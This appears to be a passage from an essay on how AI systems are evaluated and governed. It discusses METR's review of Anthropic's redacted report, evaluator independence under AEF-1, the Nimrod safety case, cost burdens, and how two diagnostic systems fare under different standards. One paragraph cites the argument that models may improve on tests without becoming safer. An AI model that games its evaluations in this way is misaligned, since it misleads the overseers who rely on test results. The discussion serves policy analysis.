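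Even narrow redactions can remove the evidence that matters most. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions force readers to take METR's word for much of the argument. They may be justified in trusting METR if its reports are usually right.

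An evaluator can make this easier by showing which of its conclusions depend on hidden evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of an Anthropic report that included five passages the public couldn't read, and METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. A company that can choose its examiners has more power over them than a bank has over its regulator.

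### Box-ticking, bad thresholds and large firms

Explicit standards can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They had left many of the hazards they identified unresolved.

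Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The standard is meant to ensure that evaluators are independent. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has been invited to invest in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses pending job offers and recent employment, and that it can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report.

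The best reply is that critics can find loopholes in a written rule and ask for them to be closed, which is harder with an unwritten habit of trust. That doesn't help if nobody closes them, and a weak standard may be worse than none if it convinces people that an evaluator is independent. Assurance 2.0 addresses the Nimrod problem more directly by making people look for reasons their case might fail, although a team under pressure could write down only the doubts it can easily answer.

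Companies can also learn to meet a standard without improving what it was meant to measure. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the same competitive pressures shape AI systems and the tests that assess them, so a model may get better at tests without becoming safer or more useful. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, think effective governance needs continuing evaluation with a basis in law, rather than occasional technical tests. Continuing evaluation is harder to prepare for, especially if evaluators sample real cases, but it costs more.

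A second objection is that a standard may set a bad threshold. Suppose a regulator required diagnostic systems to answer at least 90% of questions correctly. The dermatologist's system would pass if it answered everything, but would fail if it declined to answer the 20 in 100 questions it was least sure about. A regulator can avoid this by using words such as "adequate" or "appropriate", but then developers can't be sure what will pass. The FDA's approach is a reasonable compromise because it makes the company defend its choices for one specific use, though the FDA could still treat similar models from two companies differently.

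The third objection is that standards favour large firms. A $500,000 assessment adds 50 cents per case for a company whose system handles a million cases, but $50 per case for one whose system handles 10,000. Commenters on Rule 707 worried that the cost of experts would put poorer litigants at a disadvantage. Another advantage, according to Abdu and Jacobs (2026), is that the companies that make and sell AI also play a large part in designing and promoting evaluations.

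Matching the evidence to the risk, as the FDA proposes, reduces the burden on small companies whose systems do minor jobs. Courts could also accept published validation studies, which many litigants could share. Having no standard can also favour the powerful. If prosecutors may present a facial recognition match without an expert, the defendant has to pay someone to find its flaws. Rule 707 would put that burden on the prosecution.

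### Which system would pass

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic systems. System A got 92% of 1,000 published questions right in its developer's own test, and it doesn't explain its answers. System B got 88% right in an independent laboratory's test on 1,000 patients like the hospital's. It cites sources, and the laboratory tests every update. The standards would probably treat them differently, even where they don't strictly apply:

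| Standard | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by accuracy | First | Second |
| FDA draft | Adequate only for a minor role | Could support a larger role |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Probably excluded | Probably admitted with an expert |
| Article 15 | Complies if 92% is "appropriate" and holds up in use | Complies if 88% is "appropriate" |
| Assurance 2.0 | Fails until someone answers the doubts about the test | Passes if 88% is enough |

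Only the ranking by accuracy clearly favors A. The others give weight to how well the test matches the use, and Rule 707 also gives weight to whether someone can explain the system. If the hospital insisted on strong evidence of at least 90% accuracy, it would reject both, including a system with a better record than its dermatologists, who are right 86% of the time on their own.
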